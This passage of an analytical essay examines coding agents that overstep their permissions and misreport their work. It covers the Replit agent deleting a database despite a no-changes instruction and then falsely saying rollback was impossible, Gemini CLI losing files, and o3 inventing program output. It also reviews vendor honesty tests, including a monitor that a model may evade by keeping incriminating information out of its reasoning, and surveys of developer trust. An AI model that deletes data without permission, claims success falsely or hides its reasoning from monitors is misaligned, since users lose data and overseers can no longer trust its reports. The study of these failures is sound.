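In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, a software investor, spent nine days building an app with an agent from Replit, whose platform lets people create software by describing it. According to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*, the agent's instruction file included "NO MORE CHANGES without explicit permission" and a rule that it show all proposed changes first. The agent still ran a command that wiped the app's database of executive contacts.

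The agent admitted the deletion when Lemkin confronted it. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes the agent as calling it "a catastrophic error in judgment". The agent's clearest false statement came afterwards and was about whether the data could be recovered. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, Lemkin wrote that the agent had told him it had destroyed every version and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

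Replit's documentation contradicted the agent. Its introductory guide, as quoted by The Stack, says that a rollback discards "any database changes" made after the chosen point. A user might have believed the agent and given up on data that was still there. Hackaday repeated the agent's claim as fact, reporting that Replit had no rollback feature that could recover the project.

Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up the answer or not known about the recovery options. The second explanation is plausible, because a model can easily be wrong about the features of the product it runs in, and could also be wrong about whether old versions survived. A log would help decide between the two explanations, since a failed rollback attempt would suggest a mistake based on evidence, while no attempt would mean that the agent had presented a guess as a fact. WinBuzzer's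 *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) adds that the Replit agent had fabricated data and misreported its tests, which is harder to explain as ignorance of the product.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by announcing automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a planning-only mode for the agent. These changes should limit the damage an agent can do, but they don't make its reports more accurate.

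### The Gemini CLI files

Days later, a product manager named Anuraag Gupta lost files while trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the command line. WinBuzzer, drawing on Gupta's own analysis, gives this sequence:

1. Gupta asked the agent to rename the folder he was working in and move its contents into a new one.
2. The agent correctly replied that it could not rename a folder it was inside. It proposed creating the new folder first and then moving the files.
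3. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent continued as if it had worked.
4. It ran commands to move the files into the folder that did not exist.
5. Gupta could not find the folder and asked the agent to undo its work. The agent looked for the files in the missing folder and failed.

The agent then wrote that it had failed Gupta "completely and catastrophically". By this account, the agent's first error was an honest misreading of one command's result, and every later step depended on that reading. Gupta discovered the problem only because he looked for the folder.

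But this account may be wrong. Gupta said that when the destination of a Windows `move` command doesn't exist, the command renames the file instead, so each file had overwritten the one before. Several programmers disputed this in a Hacker News discussion reproduced by the site frontpage. One wrote that Windows refuses to run such a command on several files and shows the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". Another thought the files had probably reached a new folder one level up, and that the agent had then searched in the wrong place. If so, `mkdir` had worked and the files may have survived.

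The agent's confession can't settle the question, because it states only that `mkdir` had "likely failed silently" and that security limits prevented the agent from searching outside the project folder. The AI Incident Database's *Google Gemini CLI Reportedly Deletes User Files After Misinterpreting Command Sequence* links to what Gupta presented as the full session, but ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident* notes that he later deleted his post on GitHub.

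An accusation makes an apology a likely continuation of the conversation, whether or not the accusation is right, but news reports treated both agents' apologies as admissions. One commenter in the frontpage discussion suggested inventing a record of things the model supposedly did and asking it why it did them. He said it would give reasons for those too. Another replied that asking is still useful, because a model can search a long session record faster than a person can and may see material that the user's screen doesn't show. It therefore makes sense to ask an agent where in the log a problem began, provided that somebody then reads that part of the log.

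### Why agents make false reports

One proposed cause is a grader that checks only the final report. It rewards any false claim of success that it accepts, just as an ordinary test rewards a lucky guess. Suppose admitting failure scores 0 and an accepted claim of success scores 1. If the grader catches one false claim in five, it must deduct more than 4 points for each one it catches to make admitting failure the better choice. If it catches four in five, perhaps because it can read the log, a penalty of just over 0.25 points is enough.

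Transluce suggested something similar for o3, along with a more specific possibility. Imagining that it is running a program can help a model work out what the program would do. If training rewarded this habit when it led to correct answers, the model might later describe the imagined run as a real one. Transluce and other outsiders could not test this without access to OpenAI's training.

Lost context is another possible cause. Transluce pointed out that o3's private reasoning was removed from the conversation after each reply. When a user asked how it had found the prime number, the model had no record of what it had done, and it produced a plausible method instead of reporting that. Long coding sessions can create the same problem when the software around the model shortens earlier steps to save space.

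The third explanation is that agents mistake tool errors for successes. A programmer in the frontpage discussion had seen coding tools that did not pass a command's failure on to the model, cut off a command's output until it was useless, or left out a file the user had told them to send. The model may then report success without contradicting anything it received.

Some commands also report success after doing the wrong thing. On Linux, `mv a ../notexist` is meant to put file `a` into a folder. If the folder doesn't exist, the command moves the file up one level, renames it `notexist`, and returns 0, the exit code for success. An agent that checked the exit code would still be wrong about where the file was.

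These explanations imply different remedies. Better grading might have helped with o3-mini, which noted that it had skipped steps but denied doing so. It would do little to help an agent that never received the error message.

### How developers measure false reports

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compared GPT-5 with o3 on several tests of what it called deception. The figures are shares of responses.

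| Test | o3 | GPT-5, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| False claims in coding tasks chosen to provoke them | 47% | 17% |
| Confident answers about images that the testers had removed | 87% | 9% |
| Responses flagged as deceptive in conversations typical of ChatGPT use | 4.8% | 2.1% |

The last row is much the closest to ordinary use, although it covers more than false reports about work.

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on coding tasks and counted misleading statements in its final responses, including false reports of completed actions, tool access, checks or work still running in the background. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements about four times as often as Astra. In a second test, which required a web search but provided no working search tool, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool about ten times as often as Astra. OpenAI later ran updated versions of both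 tests on GPT-6 Sol, a less capable model than Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate was nearly 8 times GPT-6 Sol's on the first test and nearly 16 times on the second.

These ratios show a large improvement but not how common false reports remain, since a fourfold difference could mean a drop from 40% to 10% or from 4% to 1%. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to elicit dishonesty and ran the tests without the standard instructions that its products include to prevent it, so false reports should be less common in those products.

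OpenAI also estimated how Astra would behave in real work. It took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each produce the final turn, with another model simulating the tools. A monitor then flagged misbehaviour of all kinds. Serious flags were rare, at 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. Minor flags, which include overstated confidence and exaggerated success, were more common, at 13.6% of tasks for Astra and 19.5% for Sol. Flags for deception and concealed uncertainty were among those that Astra received less often than Sol.

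Part of that fall may come from how behaviour was measured. The monitor relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found elsewhere that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. OpenAI checked the effect of test awareness by leaving out tasks where either model showed it, and the gap in serious flags remained. That check does not address misbehaviour that leaves no trace in the reasoning.

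Apollo Research tested Astra on a simulated research task that involved labelling data, where false reports could be checked against the data itself. Astra falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims to a human or did not correct them. It falsified no labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do. Apollo did not regard the low rate as substantial evidence of how Astra behaves in general, because the model often wrote that it was being tested and Apollo had only three days for testing.

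Anthropic's test, in which a model summarises a coding session with failing tests and missing features, is closer to a developer's daily experience. Digital Applied (2026), citing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 3.7% for Claude Opus 4.8. An honest mistake is a less likely explanation here, because the failures are in the session the model is summarising.

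To illustrate those rates, suppose that 20 of a developer's 200 sessions end in failure, and treat each dishonest summary as a claim of success. Sonnet 4.6 would report about 193 successes, 13 of them false. Fable 5 would report about 181, one of them false. The developer would have much more reason to accept Fable's reports, but might also stop checking them and miss the false one.

The same card is less reassuring about claims the model never checked. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) summarises Anthropic's review of 886 real sessions in which its staff used Mythos 5, released alongside Fable 5. The model skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort and presented guesses as facts. A test of whether the model hides failures already in the record would not detect this, because a skipped check leaves no failure there.

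Progress has not been steady either. Anthropic's system card for the later Mythos 5.1 describes the model as "less honest under pressure" than the company's other recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false. The finding concerns instructions from whoever deploys the model, so it doesn't mean that Mythos 5.1 gives more false reports about code unprompted. OpenAI and Anthropic use different tasks and definitions, so their figures can't show which company's agents report more accurately.

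### Attaching evidence to claims

A developer can require an agent to support each claim with the command it ran and the output it received. The software around the model should supply this evidence from the log, because a model can invent evidence as easily as it invents a claim. For example, o3 displayed made-up output for a program that never ran.

The simplest way to verify a file change is a read-after-write check, in which the agent looks at the result after making the change. Gupta identified the lack of this check as the central failure in his case. Listing the parent folder after `mkdir` would have taken one more command and shown whether the new folder existed. It would also have revealed the Linux `mv` problem, which a success code would not.

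Code can be wrong even when there is evidence that its tests ran. An agent can delete a failing test and truthfully report that the rest passed, or write a test that its own faulty code is bound to pass. Reviewers therefore need to see changes to the tests as well as the results. Evidence takes time to read, so it helps most when software can check it automatically, for example by rerunning the tests on a clean copy of the code before accepting the report.

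An agent's accurate report of a mistake is more useful when there is a saved copy to restore. In one session quoted in the frontpage discussion, Claude deleted a whole file while trying to remove an unused function. It then wrote "Oops! I made a mistake" and restored the file without being asked. The user noted that Claude had used the wrong command to restore it, and that the command worked only because he had told Claude to save a version of the project after every command.

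### Training models to admit failure

OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible, such as coding jobs that needed hardware or network access the agent did not have. It also disabled tools or made them return errors. It rewarded the model for admitting that it could not finish, which reverses the incentive created by a grader that accepts any confident report. False claims on coding tasks fell from 47% for o3 to 17% for GPT-5, which is consistent with the training having worked. But GPT-5 differed from o3 in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the training's effect.

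A later OpenAI study, *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (Joglekar and colleagues, 2025), describes training a model to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it obeyed its instructions. The training rewards this confession only for honesty, and admitting misbehaviour in it does not reduce the reward for the original answer. On tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the version of GPT-5 trained this way misbehaved without confessing in an average of 4.4% of cases.

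The method doesn't stop a model from making a false claim in its main report, so a person or program has to read the confession too. A model also can't confess to a failure it hasn't detected. If the folder in Gupta's case really was missing, an agent that misread the failed `mkdir` as a success could have given an honest confession and still told him that his files were safe.

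## The view that developers learn when to trust their tools

Developers who use coding agents all day cannot check every report and every line of code, so they have to choose what to check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimated that even the company's non-technical staff would need half the working week to read all of their agents' output.

One view is that developers learn from daily use where a tool fails, so they give it more freedom where it has been reliable and watch it closely elsewhere. If so, they should become less prone to both over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output). Hallucinations would then do less harm than one would expect from models' error rates.

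### What developers said in 2024 and 2025

In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey of about 49,000 people, 84% used AI tools for development or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier. In the same survey, 33% trusted the accuracy of the output and 46% distrusted it. In 2024, 43% had trusted it, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping*, and 31% had distrusted it, according to TechRadar's *Developers are finding it hard to trust AI*. These results are consistent with developers discovering the tools' faults but still finding them useful. Waters, in *Developers Lean on AI More, But Report Growing Doubts About Accuracy*, concluded that they treat AI as a "fast, fallible collaborator".

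Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) instead reports that trust fell from 40% in 2024 to 29% in 2025. These lower figures probably leave out the 3% or so who "highly trust" AI output. Adding 3 points to each gives 43% and 32%, and the 32% is within rounding of the 33% reported elsewhere. Trust fell by about ten points on either count.

The most common complaint, which Waters reports 66% of respondents selected, was about answers that are "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said that debugging AI-generated code takes longer. (Stack Overflow's article swaps the two percentages, apparently by mistake.) An almost-right answer could be a hallucination or an ordinary code error, such as the wrong bound in a binary search, so the survey measures trust in the tools generally rather than opinions about hallucination.

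### The 2026 survey

Stack Overflow changed its trust question in 2026. Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) had 30,903 responses, of which 14,304 answered this question.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| I trust it when I can easily verify the output | 48.0% |
| I trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 16.3% |
| I trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 16.3% |
| I do not trust it for most work tasks | 12.3% |
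| I trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or I do not use AI tools | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow adds up the four answers that express some trust and reports that trust rose from 31% in 2025 to 87% in 2026. This comparison is misleading because the 2025 survey asked whether people trusted the accuracy of AI output, while the 2026 survey asked when they trusted it. A developer who accepts code only after testing it could have chosen "distrust" in 2025 and the first answer in 2026 without changing their mind. The 31% also matches neither of the figures published for 2025. The share of respondents with a favourable view of AI barely changed, from 60% to 62%, which makes a near tripling of trust unlikely.

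Still, the new question is more relevant to whether developers adjust their reliance. Nearly half of the respondents said their trust depends on whether they can check the output, and only 6.6% said their trust extended to important decisions. Consistent with this, Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 67% used AI to generate code in areas they knew and 61% to debug, but only 20% to deploy, run or troubleshoot live systems. Caution may not explain the whole difference, since many programmers never run live systems and some employers restrict what AI tools can access.

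All these figures come from volunteers. As Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, Stack Overflow promotes the survey mainly through its own website, blog and email list, so frequent users of the site are more likely to take part. These users may be more sceptical of AI than other developers, or more interested in new tools. Stack Overflow also has a commercial interest in the subject, and its 2025 article presents the site as the "human-verified source of truth" for AI-generated code.

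### Approving and interrupting

Developers' behavior is better evidence than their self-reports. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, in late 2025 and early 2026. At the time, Claude Code asked users by default to approve each action, such as running a command. Users could also turn on full automatic approval or interrupt the agent while it worked.

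| Behaviour | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Full automatic approval, as a share of sessions | about 20% (under 50 sessions) | over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Interruptions, as a share of turns | 5% (around 10 sessions) | about 9% |

Experienced users use automatic approval more and also interrupt more. A user who approves each action can stop a bad one by refusing it, whereas a user on automatic approval has to interrupt. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving every step to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

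However, the increase in interruptions doesn't show that users became better at spotting mistakes. Suppose an agent goes wrong in 10 of 100 turns and the user notices 9 of them. A user who approves each action manually could refuse all 9 bad actions without interrupting once, but after switching to automatic approval, the same user would interrupt 9 times without being any more watchful. The Decoder was more sceptical of the results, reporting that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

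The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The results cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published them five months later, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. People who distrusted the agent probably used it less or gave up, so they would be missing from the high end of the curve. Some who kept using it may just have discovered the automatic setting. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

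Data from Anthropic's staff provide some evidence that developers can intervene less while getting better results. Between August and December 2025, their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged which tasks had succeeded, and the models improved during those months. The staff may have intervened less because there was less to correct, without getting better at recognising errors.

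Records from customers who build their own agents are less encouraging. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in 87% of agents' actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on complex ones such as writing a compiler. Some decline is unavoidable because approving each step of a long task is impractical, but people supervised the work least where mistakes are probably hardest to find.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

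Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests to carry out an action but rejected 39% of the plans Claude proposed. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all approval requests turned off.

Anthropic argues that many users approve actions by reflex. It made this argument while promoting an automatic check that replaces approval requests and blocks actions it classifies as risky. A supporter of the learning view could reply that most commands are routine, and that developers sensibly save their attention for the plan, where their knowledge of the project matters most. But users may also reject a plan because they have changed their minds, even if they found no mistake in it.

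The approval rate can't show whether developers have learned when to trust the agent, because nobody knows how many of the commands they should have refused. If 3% were harmful, refusing exactly those would produce a 97% approval rate, but so would refusing 3% at random. More recent records will be even harder to interpret, because on August 14 Anthropic began making the automatic check the default for most individual and team accounts. Running without manual approval therefore no longer shows that a user chose to trust the agent.

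### Records from other researchers

Evidence from outside the companies that sell coding agents is scarcer. Anthropic cites a 2025 study by Sarkar, which found that experienced developers were more likely to accept code written by agents. These developers may get better code because they are better at directing an agent, or they may be too confident in the code they get. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, so someone would also have to check the code.

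*SWE-chat* (2026) is a public collection of coding-agent sessions that covered 707 projects by September 2026. It divides users' objections into corrections, where the user redirects the agent or supplies missing information; rejections, where the user refuses or undoes its work; and reports that the output is broken. In one session, the agent kept changing the wrong setting for an animation even though the user corrected it.

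These categories could help researchers study how developers learn. A user who rejects faulty code before running it has recognised a problem, while one who reports a failure may have accepted the code first. If experience improves judgement, rejections of bad code should rise relative to failure reports. But Claude Code's share of the collected sessions fell from 85% to 68.8% between April and September, so comparing those months would mix changes in users with changes in tools.

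### Knowledge of the task

Experience with a tool may matter less than knowledge of the task. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. A model rated each user's expertise at the particular task, so a senior engineer asking a first question about the programming language Rust would count as a beginner, while an accountant who had never used Python but knew exactly which rules a script had to follow could count as an expert.

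| Outcome | Novices | Intermediate users and above |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success, as a share of sessions | 15% | 28–33% |
| At least partial success, as a share of sessions | 77% | 91–92% |
| Abandoned without writing code, as a share of sessions that ran into trouble | 19% | 5–7% |

The figures are adjusted for factors including the type and estimated value of the task. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate level, which suggests that a working knowledge of the subject is enough to direct an agent well. Experts also delegated more. A typical request from an expert led to 12 actions by Claude, compared with 5 for a novice.

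This fits a version of the learning view in which people rely on an agent most where they can recognise a bad answer. But the measures of expertise and success overlap. The model rated expertise partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went badly might make the user look less expert. Verified success required evidence such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit approval. A developer who over-relied on Claude by confidently saving faulty code could therefore count as a success.

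### Distrust without checking

Some developers who do not fully trust AI-generated code still do not always check it. Sonar, a company that sells code-checking software, questioned over 1,100 professional developers for its 2026 State of Code survey. Of these, 96% said they did not fully trust AI-generated code, but only 48% said they always verified it before committing it (saving it to the project's history). The other 52% did not always verify it, so at least 48% of respondents neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it.

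One reason may be the effort involved, as 38% said that AI-generated code was harder to review than code from colleagues. Sonar benefits if developers seem to need help with checking, and it uses the same survey to promote its product. It reports that its customers were 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI-generated code. Companies that buy such software may be more careful in other ways, so the software may not explain the difference.

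The gap between trust and checking also doesn't necessarily mean that developers rely on AI too much. Few people would fully trust anyone's code, and a developer may reasonably skip a formal check on a changed button label. Whether the 52% are too reliant depends on which code they leave unchecked.

### Average trust and calibrated trust

A developer with calibrated trust trusts output more when it is more likely to be right. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, explain that the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance assume that each decision has a correct answer. A survey of general attitudes has no such answers to compare trust with.

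Suppose an assistant produces 100 pieces of code, 80 right and 20 wrong. The table shows three ways a developer might choose which pieces to accept without checking.

| Developer's approach | Accepted unchecked | Wrong among those accepted | Wrong, as a share of those accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts 80 at random | 80 | 16 | 20% |
| Trusts the tool less and accepts 60 at random | 60 | 12 | 20% |
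| Accepts the 60 that look safest | 60 | 3 | 5% |

The second developer trusts the assistant less than the first and lets through fewer errors, but only by checking more code. Each piece they accept is as likely to be wrong as one the first developer accepts. The third developer accepts as much code as the second but lets through a quarter as many errors. A survey that measured only trust in the assistant might not distinguish the second developer from the third.

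The fall in trust from 43% to 33% could therefore mean that developers had corrected earlier overconfidence, become too suspicious of improving models, or grown more doubtful about everything equally. The 2026 answers are closer to calibrated trust because they attach conditions to it. But "when I can easily verify the output" describes how easy an answer is to check, not how likely it is to be right. This rule works as long as the check would find the fault. Running the code exposes a call to an invented method, but not a false comment that the program uses a fixed amount of memory.

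Experience probably teaches developers most about mistakes that show up quickly, and it could make them overconfident about the rest. A developer who sees several invented function names cause errors can learn to be wary of the assistant's code for unfamiliar libraries. But if a false statement never causes a visible failure, the developer may count it as another correct answer and trust the assistant more.

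### When the model changes

Developers' experience also goes out of date as the tools change. Stack Overflow's *Developers are attached to tools because tools encode trust* (2026) compares AI tools to a kitchen knife that keeps changing its shape, weight and edge, so the cook has to relearn it each time.

GPT-5.2 guessed far more often on AA-Omniscience than GPT-5.1, which came out a month earlier. A developer who had learned to take an answer from the older model as a sign that it knew something would have had to be more cautious with the newer one. Gemini 3.1 Pro guessed much less than Gemini 3 Pro, so developers who switched to it would have been more suspicious than they needed to be. The reliability of the models' code may have changed less.

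Usage records offer weak evidence that people don't adjust their trust to each model separately. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of uninterrupted turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users were building trust and attempting more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving. If trust had closely followed each model's reliability, turn length might have changed suddenly after some releases. But people may switch models gradually, and how long an agent works depends on much besides trust.

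Some of what developers learn should carry over from one model to another. Knowing the subject, running the tests and looking up unfamiliar packages are useful with any model. A sense of which answers are safe to leave unchecked is more specific to one model. When the model changes, a developer could repeat a few tasks that the old one got wrong, but would also need to check some kinds of work it usually got right, because that is where the developer would least expect the new model to make mistakes.

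## The view that developers misjudge their tools

In several experiments, people using coding assistants misjudged how secure their code was or how much time they had saved. Experiments can reveal these errors because the researchers set the task and check the result, whereas records of daily use rarely show whether the code a developer accepted was right. If developers often don't find out that they were wrong, experience alone may not correct their trust in the assistants.

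### Security

The best-known early experiment is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022). They gave 47 people, mostly students, five short security tasks. Thirty-three participants could use an assistant built on Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, and the other 14 could not. Everyone could search the web.

One task was to open a file only if it was inside a folder called `/safedir`. The assistant often wrote code that checked only whether the file's path began with `/safedir`. The path `/safedir/../private.txt` passes that check, but the two dots make it point to a file outside the folder. One participant asked for a function with this restriction, received the flawed check and submitted it.

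The table shows the share of solutions that were secure, whether or not they did everything the task required.

| Task | With the assistant | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting text (Python) | 21% | 43% |
| Signing a message (Python) | 3% | 21% |
| Restricting access to a folder (Python) | 12% | 29% |
| Adding a database entry (JavaScript) | 36% | 50% |
| Formatting a number (C) | 21% | 14% |

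On every task, the people with the assistant rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than the people without it did.

The result is well known, but the evidence for it is limited. The comparison group had only 14 people, so each person changes a figure in the last column by about 7 percentage points. The overall effect on security, adjusted for experience, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056), and none of the five separate effects was significant after correction for multiple tests. Participants with secure solutions also trusted the assistant less, but only four people in the assistant group solved the folder task securely.

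*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) found little harm. In the study, 58 students wrote a shopping-list program in C, some with suggestions from another Codex model. The assisted students produced serious security bugs at a rate at most 10% higher than the others. In the assisted group, 63% of the bugs were in code the students wrote themselves and 36% in suggestions they accepted. The students had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests, which is closer to ordinary work than a two-hour session. Perry's C task showed no clear harm either, so the language may matter too.

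The most relevant newer study is Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, because its 44 participants were all professional developers. Each did one Java task with GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, and another without it. Everyone produced working code for the easier task, which was to connect securely to a server. The harder task was to let a program count a user's unread Gmail messages with the user's permission, and 20 of 22 participants produced working code with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it.

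None of the solutions was fully secure, although the researchers had said they would assess security. Nobody's program checked that the server's certificate matched the server's name, so an attacker could have presented a certificate for a different site. Participants acknowledged that their solution was insecure after 8 of the 44 tasks done without Copilot and 3 of the 44 done with it, a difference that could be due to chance.

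Professional developers therefore misjudged their code's security both with and without Copilot. Copilot may still have made the problem worse in practice, because it doubled the number of Gmail programs that worked but were insecure, and a program that doesn't run is unlikely to reach customers.

Only two participants deliberately asked Copilot about security. When the researchers later asked Copilot to review code from the saved sessions, it corrected 13 of 14 cases of an outdated or unspecified encryption standard, and 42% of the missing name checks. It did not mention several protections missing from the Gmail programs. Mousavi and colleagues also cite a study by Asare and colleagues of 25 students and professionals, in which Copilot improved security only on the more complex problem.

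### Time saved

The clearest case of misjudgement concerns speed. Researchers at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, paid 16 experienced developers to work on open-source projects they already contributed to, and randomly allowed or prohibited AI on each of 246 real tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). When they could use AI, the developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

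| | Change in time with AI | A task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured effect | 19% more | 71 minutes |

Economists and machine-learning experts did even worse, predicting that the tasks would take 39% and 38% less time with AI. But the developers had a reasonable idea of which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their forecasts and the actual times. Their mistake was about how AI would affect those times. Some developers found that working with AI took less effort, which may have made the time seem shorter.

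The slowdown occurred in an unusual setting. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for about five years. By contrast, programmers in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) wrote a simple web server in JavaScript, and those using Copilot finished about 56% faster.

The trial also measured beliefs about speed, which bear only indirectly on reliance. A developer who overestimates the time saved may use the tool too often and still check every line. The developers in the trial were wrong about the tool's overall value to them, but they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

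METR (2026) began a larger trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took an estimated 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

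METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably put off other developers. Participants running several agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task took. METR is now considering shorter, more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and assigning each developer to work entirely with or without AI.

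The change from a slowdown to a likely speedup does not show that developers now judge the tools accurately, because METR's results from the second trial include no comparable figure for perceived speed. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent said AI tools had tripled their speed, whereas taking 18% less time means working only 1.2 times as fast. The respondents and tasks were different, and the trial probably missed the largest gains, so this is weak evidence that developers still overestimate the tools' effect on their speed. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, perhaps because they knew about the earlier result.

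### Learning with an assistant

Developers need skill to catch a model's errors, as Anthropic points out in its account of an experiment on whether AI help weakens that skill. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. All had at least a year of Python experience but had never used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half had access to an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write complete solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

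The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01) and was not significantly faster. That gap is about 15% of the available points, although the paper gives 17%. The gap was widest on the debugging questions, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own.

The assistant affected people differently. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the people who had access to it into six groups.

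| How they used the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Only had it write code, and pasted that in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Asked questions at first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
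| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |

These groups are tiny, and the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked questions may have been more interested in learning, so telling everyone to do the same might not raise their scores as much.

The experiment shows that people learned less in a single session, not that experienced developers lose existing skills. Evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming site, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records showed stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except for those on the rosters of two elite contests. Less committed learners may use AI more, which could explain the slower improvement. The same problem affects a result from outside programming. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human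 Skill Development* (2026), people who had requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was withdrawn.

### Catching errors in generated code

Researchers can test over-reliance directly by giving people faulty output and recording what they do with it. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) traced 71 attempts at tasks in which a coding agent's work contained a silent defect, one that produces no error message. One defect was in the refund rules.

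Suppose a shop's program refunds the full price even when the customer bought the item at a discount. Rerunning an example with a full-price order gives the right answer, and the agent may approve its own code if asked to check it. To catch the fault, the user has to try a discounted order or read the code closely, then correct the rule and test the new version. The study found that people could fail at any of these stages, and some did not fix a defect even after seeing evidence of it. Their checking improved in the second round, which somewhat supports the view that developers learn.

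In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who knew more about programming were better at telling when to follow a chatbot's recommendations. Nothing the researchers measured beforehand predicted over-reliance, but students who had relied on the chatbot too much tended to trust it more afterwards (a correlation of 0.44). They may have counted the chatbot's mistakes as successes because they never noticed them.

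How carefully developers read generated code may matter more than their years of experience. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*, Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh and observed 14 others using their own tools. Developers who read generated code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Whether they understood the code depended on having written it or on shared team conventions, not on seniority. Almost everyone surveyed (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI-generated code that turned out to contain a subtle bug, but this figure is not very informative because most programmers could say the same about a colleague's code.

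Few studies have measured how time pressure or the length of a change affects the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. This is a serious gap because coding agents produce long changes and developers often review them in a hurry.

Having a model review the code first may not solve the problem. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled study in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews increased the number of minor issues they found but not the number of serious ones, and saved them no time. The reviews drew the developers' attention to what the model had noticed.

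### Rejecting code that works

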